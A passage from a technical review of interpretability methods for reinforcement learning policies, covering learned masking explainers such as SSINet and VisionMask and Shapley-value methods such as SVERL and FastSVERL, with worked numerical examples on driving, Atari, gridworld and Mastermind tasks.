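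The remaining term, the total variation TV, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values and so favours smooth masks. A rough mask can act as an attack on the network. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph of a tabby cat that a classifier no longer recognises once the image is multiplied by a mask, though people can hardly see the change. An explainer could lower its loss by producing such patterns instead of finding relevant pixels. They also varied the replacement image at random during training to keep the explainer from tailoring its masks to one kind of replacement. Half the time it was a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, and otherwise it was a random colour with noise.

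### SSINet

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, applied the recipe to policies that act on images. Their explainer, SSINet, borrows half of the policy it explains. They divide the policy network into a feature extractor f_e, which compresses the frame into a small grid of learned features, and an action predictor f_a, which turns the grid into an action. SSINet uses the same feature extractor as its encoder and adds a decoder f_d that expands the grid back to the size of the frame. The main version is a U-Net, a design from image segmentation in which extra connections carry fine detail from the encoder to the decoder. The mask and the masked state are

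$$m(s) = \sigma\bigl(f_d(f_e(s))\bigr), \qquad \tilde s = m(s) \odot s$$

where σ squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1.

Training has two stages. Shi and colleagues first train the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and run it to record 50,000 pairs of states and actions. They then freeze the feature extractor and the action predictor and train only the decoder, with the loss

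$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(\tilde s_i) - \pi(s_i) \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert m(s_i) \rVert_1$$

The sum runs over a batch of N = 32 states, and ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask values. Training takes thirty passes through the recordings, or about 47,000 updates.

Reusing the encoder speeds up training, and Shi and colleagues believe it also reduces overfitting and keeps the mask compatible with the policy. However, it ties the explainer to the policy's design. In their experiments, the explainer and the policy have the same architecture from the start, but someone whose existing policy has a different architecture might have to train a new encoder.

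The main test environment was Duckietown, a driving simulator in which the policy receives a colour image of 120 × 160 pixels and outputs a speed and a steering angle. α was set to 0.04. Taken literally, the formula would give a full mask of 19,200 pixels a penalty of 768, while the largest possible error in two outputs between −1 and 1 would add only 4, so the implementation presumably averages the mask values. The invented example below assumes this and shows how α determines the choice between masks when the policy outputs (0.6, −0.2) for the full frame.

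| Mask | Share of frame kept | Output on masked frame | Action term | Loss at α = 0.04 | Loss at α = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | (0.60, −0.20) | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.0800 |
| Both lane lines | 30% | (0.58, −0.20) | 0.0002 | 0.0122 | 0.0242 |
| Nearby parts of the lines | 10% | (0.50, −0.10) | 0.0100 | 0.0140 | 0.0180 |
| Nothing | 0% | (0.00, 0.00) | 0.2000 | 0.2000 | 0.2000 |

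At α = 0.04, the best of these masks keeps both lines. Doubling α makes the smaller mask better, even though that mask changes the steering and speed noticeably more.

Shi and colleagues found this kind of shrinkage when they trained explainers with different values of α. As α rose, the masks narrowed to the inner sides of the yellow centre line and the white edge line, and nearby stretches of line stayed in the masks longer than distant ones. They interpreted the order of disappearance as a ranking of importance. The order at least partly reflects importance relative to size, since keeping a large feature adds a larger penalty than keeping a small one. The two sides of a painted line also carry nearly the same information, so the outer side could disappear first even if the policy responds to both.

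The choice of α also affects how well the policy drives on masked frames. Shi and colleagues marked the right edge line and the centre line by hand as the relevant features. They measured what share of these features each mask kept and what share of the background it removed. Neither measure alone predicted the return well, but their product accounted for 50% to 76% of the variation in return across masks on four maps. A low α leaves distracting background in the frame, while a high α starts to remove the lines.

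For Atari games, the policy receives four stacked frames, but SSINet produces one mask and applies it to all four. The mask can show that the policy relies on the area around the ball but not which frames it relies on, so it can't distinguish reliance on the ball's position from reliance on its movement.

### The black feature in Tennis

Multiplying a frame by a mask turns discarded pixels black, which is a problem when an important feature is already black. Shi and colleagues encountered this in the Atari game Tennis. A black pixel has the value 0, and 0 times any mask value is still 0. The pixel's mask value therefore has no effect on the action term, while the size penalty pushes it down. As a result, the feature can get a score of zero even though it remains unchanged in the masked frame.

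A black object disappears if the mask turns the lighter background around it black. To preserve the policy's action, the explainer has to keep those background pixels. The map may then highlight the court and leave a hole where the relevant feature is, which makes it more misleading.

Shi and colleagues addressed the problem by adding a small value to every pixel before applying the mask. If black becomes 0.05, for example, masking changes it from 0.05 to 0, and the explainer can detect the change. But the change is small, and the policy now receives frames slightly brighter than those it trained on. Masking pixels to a reference value other than black deals with the cause directly.

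### VisionMask

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) take that approach with VisionMask in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, and they also produce a separate mask for each action. Their policy for Super Mario Bros. has seven actions, so the explainer outputs seven masks per state, each intended to show what in the state supports one action. The explainer is a separate network based on DeepLabv3, another segmentation design, and shares nothing with the policy.

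The reference value depends on the game. In Super Mario Bros. it is the background colour of the current scene, and in the submarine game Seaquest it is an image of the empty sea with an empty oxygen bar. In Super Mario Bros., the policy chose the same action on the masked state as on the full one in 97.8% of test states with the background as reference, compared with 95.9% for black and 94.4% for blur. However, someone has to work out a suitable background for each game.

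One training step begins with a recorded state and the action a that the policy chose there. The explainer outputs K masks, one per action. Each mask m_i produces two altered states, one that keeps the selected region and one that keeps only the rest:

$$s_i = s \odot m_i + r \odot (1-m_i), \qquad \tilde s_i = s \odot (1-m_i) + r \odot m_i$$

The frozen policy runs on all of them, which takes 14 queries for Mario's seven actions. Let z_ij be its logit for action j under mask i. Two losses concern the chosen action:

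$$L_{pos} = -\frac{1}{K}\log\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ai}}}, \qquad L_{neg} = -\frac{1}{K}\log\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ia}}}$$

The first compares actions under one mask and is small if the mask for action a makes the policy choose a. The second compares masks for one action and is small if no other mask gives a an equally high logit. Suppose a policy with three actions chose "jump", and its logits under the three masks are as follows:

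| | Left | Jump | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for "left" | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mask for "jump" | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Mask for "right" | 0 | 2 | 2 |

L_pos uses the middle row. The softmax gives "jump" a share of 0.84, so the loss is about 0.06. L_neg uses the middle column, where the share is only 0.67 and the loss is about 0.14. The L_neg loss comes mainly from the mask for "right", which still contains much of the evidence for jumping. Training will remove that evidence from the mask.

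The next loss concerns the discarded regions. With p̃_ij for the probability of action j when the policy receives only what mask i leaves out, it is

$$L_{ne} = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j} \tilde p_{ij}\log \tilde p_{ij}$$

This is the negative entropy, which is lowest when the policy gives every action the same probability. The final loss controls the size of the masks, where Z is the number of pixels:

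$$L_{area} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \Bigl|\, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} m_k[x,y] - a_{max} \Bigr|$$

The total loss is L_pos + L_neg + λ_ne L_ne + λ_area L_area. Backpropagation computes how this loss depends on the explainer's parameters by working backward through the policy, the masks and then the explainer. Only the explainer's parameters are updated, and the next step starts with new states.

### What the VisionMask losses favour

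SSINet's loss is smallest when the output on the masked state equals the original output. VisionMask's L_pos instead keeps falling as the probability of the chosen action approaches 1, whatever that probability was originally. If a policy gave "left" 40% and "right" 35%, VisionMask could reduce its loss by hiding everything that favours "right". The resulting mask would show what favours "left" but not how close the decision was.

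A mask can score better on L_neg by raising all the logits together, even though this doesn't change the action probabilities. For example, adding 2 to every logit in the middle row of the table reduces L_neg from 0.14 to 0.02. The earlier perturbation methods had a similar problem with changes that affect every action. Zuo and colleagues also trained VisionMask on policies whose logits are Q-values, and for these a rise in all the logits means only that the masked state has a higher estimated value.

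Requiring the policy to become undecided works better in some situations than in others. The hazard policy drives on with probability 0.9 when both sensors are off, so removing all evidence of danger produces another confident decision. The entropy is the same as when the policy brakes with probability 0.9, so the entropy loss can't distinguish a mask that captures both sensors from one that captures only one. Dabkowski and Gal's term can, because it measures the probability of the original choice.

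Zuo and colleagues' tests on Super Mario Bros. suggest that the entropy loss matters little. They measured how quickly the chosen action's probability fell as they removed the highest-scoring pixels, with a lower score meaning a faster fall. The score was 23.7 with only the two action losses and 23.8 after they added the entropy loss. Adding the area loss lowered it to 20.4, and a measure of how concentrated the maps are rose from 23.8 to 62.3. The share of states with an unchanged action fell slightly, from 96.5% to 95.9%.

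The area loss penalises masks smaller than a_max as well as larger ones, because its formula takes an absolute value. Zuo and colleagues want the loss to limit the largest area but still allow an empty mask for an action that nothing in the state supports. With their preferred setting of 0.1, it instead pulls every mask towards an average value of 10%, so a map for an unchosen action may highlight something only because the loss penalises an empty mask.

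Maps for unchosen actions also deserve caution because no loss requires them to produce those actions. If the policy jumps in some state, the mask for "left" doesn't have to make it go left there. The mask has to avoid supporting the jump, leave the policy undecided about the rest, and have the right size. The explainer learns which features favour "left" from other states in which the policy did go left.

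### From classifiers to policies

VisionMask extends the classifier method of Stalder and colleagues, which also outputs one mask per class. During training, their method merges the masks of all the classes present in a photograph into a target mask, by taking the highest value at each pixel, and merges the others into a non-target mask. The classifier then runs on the target region and on its complement. The non-target mask is used only in the penalties for size and roughness.

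Separate masks seem to work well for classifiers. For photographs containing a cat, Stalder and colleagues' classifier had an average confidence in "cat" of 73% with the full picture, 61% with the cat mask and 6% with the dog mask. When they trained the same explainer with Dabkowski and Gal's loss, confidence in "cat" was still 59% with the dog mask. Dabkowski and Gal had a related problem with their own network, which takes a class name as an extra input. It learned to mark the dominant object regardless of the name, until they supplied a false name in 30% of cases and penalised any mask the network produced for it.

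Zuo and colleagues argue that merging the other masks loses too much information for policies. A good classifier assigns near-zero probability to wrong labels, but a policy may assign a second action almost the same probability as the first. They therefore run the policy on each action's mask separately.

| | SSINet | Stalder and colleagues | VisionMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks per input | One | One per class | One per action |
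| Training target | Policy's full output | Correct labels from the dataset | Policy's chosen action |
| Discarded region | No requirement | Classifier undecided | Policy undecided |
| Size control | Penalty on mask values | Penalty, with a minimum and maximum area | Pull towards a set area |
| Smoothness term | No | Yes | No |
| Replacement | Black | Zero | Usually the game's background |

The training target matters when the network being explained makes a mistake. Stalder and colleagues use the correct labels so that the explainer also learns masks for objects the classifier misses, and they assume the classifier performs very well on its training images. A policy has no list of correct actions, and Zuo and colleagues train the explainer on the actions the policy chose, so the masks also explain its mistakes.

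### What a trained mask establishes

A low action-matching loss shows that the kept pixels are jointly sufficient to match the agent's actions, but only on average over the recorded states and for the reference value used in training.

Whether a mask is sufficient depends on what fills the rest of the frame. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) search for a sufficient mask separately for each image and limit their claim to the composite image used in the search. A policy that drives correctly with the surroundings painted grey might behave differently with other surroundings.

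A low average loss can hide failures in individual states. If a pedestrian appears in 50 of 50,000 recorded states, those states make up 0.1% of the training examples, so an explainer can handle them badly and still have a low loss. VisionMask's figure of 95.9% on Super Mario Bros. means that the mask fails to preserve the action in about one test state in 25. These test states came from the same recordings as the training states. Sarpong and Commey note that the explainer is itself a model that needs checking. *Learn to Rank* (2026), an explainer for image classifiers, compromises between training and search by allowing a few steps of refinement on each input after the prediction.

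States outside the recordings are harder still. Shi and colleagues trained their driving policy on one Duckietown map and tested it on ten. On nine of them, its return was higher with masked frames than with full ones. They took this as evidence that the masks keep relevant information and remove distractions. The masks must also have changed the policy's behaviour, because masks that preserved every action would have left the return unchanged.

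On two of the harder maps, the policy got stuck at a corner surrounded by grass and a lake. The masks had moved from the white edge line to the lake and grass, and Shi and colleagues concluded that the policy's attention had shifted. This is plausible, but the scene was also new to the explainer, so the decoder may have marked the wrong area even if the policy's attention had not changed.

A mask that works in a given state doesn't show that every kept feature is necessary or that the policy ignores the features left out, as the two hazard sensors illustrate. To test necessity, Zuo and colleagues removed single objects in some states. In one of them, removing either a Goomba (a walking enemy) or the top of a pipe changed Mario's action from an accelerating jump to the right to a plain jump.

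All these losses concern the action at a single step. Saulières describes a later method that instead compares the rewards the policy collects from the original and masked states.

### Training without gradients through the policy

SSINet and VisionMask need more access to the policy during training than afterwards. Training the explainer requires backpropagating through the policy, so the researcher needs the policy network and its parameters, and every step from pixels to output must be differentiable. After training, VisionMask needs only the state to produce its masks and the policy's action to select the relevant one. SSINet also needs its copy of the policy's encoder. Each explainer is specific to one policy and can become outdated if that policy is trained further.

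Pan, Moniz and Chawla (2024), in *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer*, avoid these gradients by using reinforcement learning to train the explainer. Their method, FEX, explains classifiers. For an input x, the explainer outputs a probability λ_i of keeping each feature i, and the algorithm draws several random masks from these probabilities. Each mask m earns a reward

$$c(m,x) = \frac{f(m \odot x)}{K_m}$$

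where f is the classifier's probability for the class in question and K_m is the number of features kept. The explainer's parameters then move in the direction

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t} \nabla \log q(m_t \mid x)\,A(x,m_t)\Bigr]$$

Here q(m | x) is the probability that the explainer draws mask m, and the advantage A is proportional to the mask's reward minus the expected reward, which a second network estimates. Training makes masks more likely when their reward is higher than expected. The formula uses the gradient of q but not of the classifier f, so training only requires the classifier's outputs. Drawing five masks at a time worked better than drawing one, and drawing ten gave no further improvement.

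Dividing the probability by the number of features replaces the size penalty, but α can then no longer be chosen. If one feature gives a probability of 0.5 and two give 0.9, the rewards are 0.5 and 0.45, so the single feature earns the higher reward despite the much lower confidence.

Training on this reward also moves the explainer away from the attribution that Pan and colleagues start from, which scores a feature by adding up the rewards of all the masks containing it. The two hazard sensors each score 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35. But the expected reward is highest when the explainer always keeps one sensor and always drops the other. Apart from the effect of some smaller regularising terms, training therefore leads to one of the two smallest sufficient masks instead of equal scores for both sensors.

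Pan and colleagues tested FEX on images and text, not on policies that act in an environment. Adapting it to policies is in principle a small change, because the probability of the chosen action can replace the class probability. Researchers could then use learned explainers on policies they can query but not inspect.

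## How can a network learn Shapley values for a policy?

Shapley values divide the credit for an action among the features, whereas a mask only shows which features are enough to preserve it. A network can learn to predict Shapley values in a single forward pass, but training it is difficult because exact values usually take too much computation to use as training examples.

The Shapley formula uses the value of all 2ⁿ subsets of a state's n features, and each value is an average over states. The work for one explanation therefore grows with 2ⁿ × |S|, where |S| is the number of states. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) used several versions of the code-breaking game Mastermind. The smallest has 8 features and 53 states, which gives about 13,600 terms. The largest has 36 features and at least 280 billion states, which gives about 2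 × 10²² terms. They could compute exact Shapley values for an action's probability only up to 15 features and a little over 100,000 states.

*Verified SHAP* (2026) extends the feasible range for neural networks by computing guaranteed bounds on each Shapley value. These bounds can become tight before the algorithm has examined every subset of features, but the number of subsets still doubles with each extra feature.

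### Acting on part of a state

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), Beechey, Smith and Şimşek developed SVERL, a framework for applying Shapley values to agents, which they extended in 2025. It has three targets: behaviour (the probability of an action), outcome (the return the agent actually collects) and prediction (an estimate of that return). Each has its own characteristic function and therefore its own Shapley values.

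For behaviour, the characteristic function is the average action probability over the visited states that share the known features:

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \mathbb{E}[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C] = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a)$$

Here C is the set of known features and s_C is their values in state s. The weight p^π(s′ | s_C) is the fraction of the agent's visits to states with those values that are visits to s′. Beechey and colleagues prove that this average is closest to the original policy, in mean squared error, of all policies that see only the features in C. For prediction, the estimated return of s′ replaces π(s′, a).

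For outcome, the agent acts on the partial information, and the characteristic function is the return it then collects:

$$\tilde v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}_\mu[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad \mu(s_t,a) = \begin{cases} \tilde\pi_s^a(C) & \text{if } s_t = s \\ \pi(s_t,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

G_t is the return from time t, and μ is a policy that differs from the original only in state s.

One of their test environments is small enough to work through by hand. It is a grid two squares wide and four high, and its features are the agent's column x and row y. Each move costs 1 point and reaching the top row earns 10. An episode starts in either square of the bottom row. The square above the bottom-left one is missing, so an optimal agent moves east from the bottom left and north from everywhere else. A move into the gap or off the grid costs a point and leaves the agent where it is. This agent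 makes 1/7 of its moves from the bottom-left square and 2/7 from each of the three squares below the goal in the right-hand column. Applied to the bottom-left square, the three definitions give these values:

| Known features | Probability of "east" | Return collected | Return predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.14 | 0 | 7.71 |
| Row y only | 0.33 | 4 | 6.67 |
| Column x only | 1 | 6 | 6 |
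| Both | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| **Shapley value of x** | 0.76 | 4 | −1.19 |
| **Shapley value of y** | 0.10 | 2 | −0.52 |

If the agent knows only that it is in the bottom row, it moves east with probability 1/3, because a third of its visits to that row are to the left-hand square. It then needs three attempts on average to leave the square, followed by three moves north, so its average return is 10 − 3 − 3 = 4. If it knows neither feature, leaving takes seven attempts on average and the return falls to 0. These outcome scores match Beechey and colleagues' finding that x contributes exactly twice as much as y in this square.

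The prediction scores are negative because the bottom-left square is worth 6 points, less than the 7.71 for the average visited state, and both features help to reveal this. Behaviour scores also measure differences from the agent's average. Beechey and colleagues prove that, for both kinds of score, each feature's scores average to zero over the states the agent visits, so this average can't show which features matter most overall.

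Partial information can also make the correct move less likely. In the bottom-right square, knowing only the row, y, lowers the probability of the correct move, north, from 0.86 to 0.67, so y has a negative outcome score there.

### Why outcomes need a changed policy

Prediction scores come from averaging value estimates, which never changes what the agent does, so they can miss features that affect the outcome. In Tic-Tac-Toe, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its predicted return is 0 in every state and every square has a prediction score of 0. But when the agent has to block a winning line, the opponent's two marks have the highest outcome scores, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block. The value maps of Greydanus and colleagues also concern prediction, since they measure changes in the network's estimate and not in the points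 the agent goes on to win.

The policy changes only in state s so that the scores measure the effect of the features in that state. If the agent couldn't see x or y at any point in the episode, the return from the bottom-left square would also reflect mistakes later in the route. Beechey and colleagues also have a global version that removes features in every state. In this grid it gives scores of 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y, which measure their importance to the task as a whole.

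In the road-sign example, the sign's direction and distance each score 0.25 for the right turn at the first junction and 0 for the return. At the next junction, where a wrong turn leads off the map, each feature scores 2.5 for the return. *BXRL* (2026) points out that, under this definition, a feature can be central to how the environment works and still score zero if it doesn't help the agent make better decisions.

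The scores are most informative when some clues are redundant and others are not. In a 4 × 4 game of Minesweeper with two hidden mines, several opened squares revealed where one mine was, but only one square revealed where the other was. That square had by far the highest outcome score.

Earlier studies mostly applied SHAP, a software package for Shapley values, directly to a policy or value function. SHAP ignores the known features when it fills in the unknown ones, which in the grid could put the agent in the missing square. Averaging over visited states avoids impossible inputs, but it can give credit to a feature that is only correlated with one the policy uses.

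### Sampling for one state

Beechey and colleagues outline a sampling procedure for behaviour scores. It puts the features in a random order and takes C to be the features before feature i. It then draws one visited state s′ that matches s on C and i, and another, s″, that only has to match s on C. The difference π(s′, a) − π(s″, a) is one sample of i's contribution, and the average over many samples converges to the Shapley value.

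This is a perturbation method, so the researcher has to start again for every new state and discard the results if the policy changes. Outcome scores take more computation because the agent has to play on from the state to measure its return. Newer samplers such as *ShapleyOG* (2026) choose each subset based on the values observed so far, which makes better use of a limited number of queries, but they still have to be rerun for each input.

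### Shapley values as a least-squares problem

To train an explainer without correct Shapley values, researchers need a loss that is lowest when the scores are right. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, took one from a 1988 result in game theory. Suppose someone tries to predict the value of every subset by adding up one fixed score per feature:

$$v(C) \approx v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in C} \phi_i$$

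These sums can't match every subset if the features interact. The Shapley values are the scores that come closest, in the sense that they solve

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{C \sim p}\Bigl[\bigl(v(C) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C}\phi_i\bigr)^2\Bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in F}\phi_i = v(F) - v(\emptyset)$$

where F is the full set of n features and the probability of drawing a subset is

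$$p(C) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)}$$

This weighting favours very small and very large subsets. With eight features, for example, subsets of one feature are sampled about 2.3 times as often as subsets of four. LIME's linear fit gives Shapley values if it uses these weights and requires the scores to sum to the difference between the model's output with all features and its output with none. KernelSHAP, a method in the SHAP package, estimates Shapley values this way by sampling subsets and solving a separate fit for each input.

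FastSHAP replaces the free scores with the output of a network and averages the error over many inputs. For a classifier with input x and class y, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y,C}\Bigl[\bigl(v_{x,y}(C) - v_{x,y}(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Each training step draws an input, a class and a subset C of the features. It adds up the network's scores for the features in C, compares the sum with v(C) − v(∅), and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. In practice, Jethani and colleagues use several subsets per input and pair each with its complement, which makes the updates less noisy.

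The network's raw scores won't usually add up to v(F) − v(∅), so the method divides the gap equally among the features:

$$\phi_i \leftarrow \phi_i + \frac{1}{n}\Bigl(v(F) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{j \in F}\phi_j\Bigr)$$

In the grid, which has two features, p draws only the subsets {x} and {y}. For the returns in the table, the loss is lowest when x scores 6 and y scores 4, because those are the gains from knowing each feature alone. These scores add up to 10, but the return rises only from 0 to 6. Subtracting 2 from each score removes the excess and gives the exact Shapley values, 4 for x and 2 for y.

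Jethani and colleagues prove that the correction never increases an imperfectly trained network's total squared error, but it can make an individual score worse. If the network gave 4.6 for x and 2 for y, the correction would change them to 4.3 and 1.7. The total squared error would fall from 0.36 to 0.18, but the score for y would no longer be correct. The correction also gives an irrelevant feature an equal share of any gap.

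Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on data about incomes, bank marketing, bankruptcies and news articles, with between 12 and 96 features. Sampling methods needed roughly 200 to 2,000 evaluations of the model per input to match the accuracy of FastSHAP's single forward pass. The correction worked best when they also applied it during training. On the income data, the average distance from the true values was 0.050 without the correction, 0.041 when they applied it only after training, and 0.023 when they applied it both during and after training.

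### FastSVERL

In November 2025, Beechey and Şimşek adapted this approach to policies. Their method, FastSVERL, trains a characteristic model to estimate the value of any subset of features in any state. It then trains a Shapley model on those estimates.

For behaviour, the characteristic model minimises

$$L(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,C}\bigl[\bigl(\pi(s,a) - \hat\pi(s,a \mid C;\beta)\bigr)^2\bigr]$$

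The states come from the agent's own experience, while the actions and feature subsets are random. The network receives the state with each missing feature replaced by a placeholder, a number that no feature can take. Very large placeholders made training unstable, so Beechey and Şimşek used values close to the normal range. The target is always the policy's output for the complete state, so the policy never has to process an altered state.

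This loss can't generally reach zero, because the same masked input can have different targets. If the network knows only that the agent is in the bottom row of the grid, the correct probability of "east" is 1 in the left-hand square and 0 in the right-hand one. The network receives the same input in both cases and has to give a single answer q. The left-hand square accounts for a third of the cases, so the average squared error is

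$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1-q)^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}q^2$$

This is lowest at q = 1/3, the average of the targets and the exact value of the characteristic function. The remaining error of 2/9, or about 0.22, comes from the missing column, and further training can't remove it. The training loss alone therefore doesn't show how accurate the characteristic model is.

The Shapley model φ(s, a; θ) outputs one score per feature for a given state and action. It uses FastSHAP's loss with action probabilities as the values:

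$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,C}\Bigl[\bigl(\tilde\pi_s^a(C) - \tilde\pi_s^a(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C}\phi_i(s,a;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

In practice, the characteristic model supplies the values, and the equal-split correction is applied after training. Beechey and Şimşek prove that both models would give exact values for every state the agent visits if the networks were flexible enough and training reached the lowest possible loss. Prediction scores use the same two losses, with value estimates instead of action probabilities.

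Outcome scores need a further network, because the return under an altered policy depends on what happens next in the environment. Every combination of a state to explain, s_e, and a subset C defines a different altered policy. Even the smallest Mastermind game has 13,568 such combinations. FastSVERL covers them all with one value network V that takes s_e and C as additional inputs and minimises

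$$L(\beta) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\bigl(r + \gamma V'(s' \mid s_e, C) - V(s \mid s_e, C;\beta)\bigr)^2\bigr]$$

Here r is the reward for one step, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and V′ is an older, periodically updated copy of the network. The network learns each state's value from the next reward and its own estimate of the next state's value, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

To collect data, the agent plays while the algorithm draws a random s_e and C at each step. If the agent is in s_e, it acts on only the features in C, using the characteristic model's probabilities. Otherwise it follows its normal policy. Another version learns action-values from the agent's stored training experience. It needs no new play, but the stored experience must cover what the altered policy would do. Neither version has a proof of convergence.

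### Accuracy and accumulated errors

The smallest game, Mastermind-222, has a hidden code of two letters, each A or B, and the agent has two guesses. Each guess takes up four features: its two letters and two clues, which count the correct letters in the right position and in the wrong position. The game is small enough that Beechey and Şimşek could compare FastSVERL's estimates with exact values. They explained an agent based on a deep Q-network and trained the explanation models 20 times. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour characteristic, the outcome characteristic and the outcome Shapley values.

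A squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which is small for an estimated return because returns in this game range from −2 to 1. The same error could matter more for Shapley values, which divide a change in return among eight features.

Errors also pass from one network to the next. Models trained on another network's estimates were less accurate than those trained on exact values. *BXRL* likewise describes approximation error as the drawback of sharing computation across states.

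The equal-split correction doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the characteristic model estimated the probability of "east" as 0.43 instead of 0.33 when only the row is known. Even a perfectly trained Shapley model would then score y 0.05 too high and x 0.05 too low. The scores would still add up to the right total, so there would be no gap to correct.

Beechey and Şimşek therefore tried leaving out the characteristic model. Whenever the Shapley model's loss needs the value of a subset C, this variant draws a single visited state s′ that matches s on C and uses π(s′, a) as the target:

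$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,C,s'}\Bigl[\bigl(\pi(s',a) - \tilde\pi_s^a(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C}\phi_i(s,a;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

When only the row is known in the grid, the target is 1 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. Squared error pulls the network towards the average of these targets, just as it does for the characteristic model. The noise raises the loss by an amount that doesn't depend on the scores, so it doesn't change the best scores.

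On Mastermind-222, the single-sample variant halved the total training needed for behaviour scores and was as accurate as training on exact values. It finished before the standard version began training its Shapley model. It reduced training only slightly for outcome scores, because most of that training goes into the value network, which the variant still needs.

The variant depends on finding matching states in the agent's stored experience. This is easy with 53 states. In a large environment, s itself may be the only stored state that matches on many features, and the target is then π(s, a), as if the missing features made no difference.

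### A Mastermind board

Beechey and Şimşek also published an explanation from Mastermind-463, the version with 36 features. The code has four letters, each A, B or C, and the agent has six guesses. After four guesses, the board was as follows:

| Guess | Letters | Correct, right position | Correct, wrong position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A A C A | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | C C C C | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | C B C C | 2 | 2 |
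| 4 | B C C C | 2 | 2 |

The agent's next guess was CCCB. The most influential features in FastSVERL's explanation came from guesses 2 to 4, while guess 1 and the two unused rows had neutral scores. Beechey and Şimşek consider this consistent with a logical strategy. Guess 2 shows that the code contains exactly three Cs, and guesses 3 and 4 show that the other letter is a B. They describe guess 1 as redundant by this stage.

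But guess 1 is needed to work out the code. Guesses 3 and 4 rule out a B in the second and first positions, which leaves CCBC and CCCB. Only guess 1 distinguishes between them. Its single C is in the third position, and the clue shows that this is correct, so the code must be CCCB.

The neutral score for guess 1 could still be right about the policy, because the agent may always try CCCB first when these two codes remain, whatever it learned from guess 1. Or the score may be wrong, and the game is too large to check it against an exact value. Changing the clue for guess 1 and running the policy again would help show which is true, although the agent might never reach the altered board in play.

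The neutral scores for the unused rows are correct for at least the sixth and last row, but this is an easy test because that row is always empty when the agent guesses and so carries no information.

A convincing interpretation isn't good evidence that the scores are correct. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues explained why a taxi's y coordinate contributed more than its x coordinate in one state of the game Taxi. They later reported that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates.

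### Continuous control, images and users

The FastSVERL experiments all use discrete actions. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, SVERL can divide up the policy's average action instead of a probability. Beechey and colleagues developed the theory for this case but gave no worked example. Beechey and Şimşek expect their networks to adapt easily to continuous actions but did not test this.

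Continuous states are a more serious obstacle. The method averages over states that share certain features, but two recorded states rarely have exactly the same speed or joint angle. The characteristic model may generalise from similar states, but the single-sample variant needs exact matches. Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge that stored experience covers large continuous spaces only sparsely. They suggest training another model to represent the distribution of states the agent visits, but that model would add its own errors.

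Images also have thousands of features. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) applies SVERL's characteristic function to Atari agents, but first compresses each stack of frames into 16 learned features. This makes the calculation much smaller, but each score then applies to a learned feature, and someone still has to work out what that feature represents in the game.

Beechey and Şimşek did not test whether FastSVERL's scores help people understand an agent, but they consider user studies essential, partly because such studies could reveal when the approximations become unreliable. Qian and colleagues did include human participants, but asked them about simpler policies, such as decision trees, that imitate the original agent.

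## Should an explanation preserve the action, the reward or the rest of the episode?

SSINet and VisionMask learn masks that preserve the policy's action. In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that agents are trained to seek reward and that actions are only a means to it. In their view, action matching explains a neural network's calculation rather than the agent.

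Yang and colleagues give two examples of problems with action matching. In the first, a car that meets oncoming traffic can move left by 0.12 or by 0.15. Both moves avoid the collision and earn the same reward, but action matching counts the difference as an error, so the explainer may mark extra features to reproduce the exact number. In the second, two agents face the same balls and both move right. The first agent earns points for catching balls and is moving toward the middle ball, while the second earns points for avoiding balls and is moving away from the left ball. Yang and colleagues argue that action matching would explain both agents in the same way because their actions are the same.

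The ball example is weaker than the driving example because an action-matching explainer also runs the policy on masked frames, where the two agents can act differently even though they act the same on the full frame. If the catcher relies on the middle ball, hiding that ball changes its move. Hiding the left ball changes the move of the agent that avoids it. The explainer can therefore produce different masks for the two agents.

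A mask doesn't show what the agent is trying to achieve. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites an earlier argument that explanations of actions should refer to goals, and treats rewards as a proxy for an agent's goals. It adds that rewards alone usually aren't a complete explanation.

### Training an explainer on rewards

RL-in-RL, a method by Yang and colleagues, keeps most of SSINet's design but changes the target. The action based on the masked frame should earn the same reward as the one based on the full frame.

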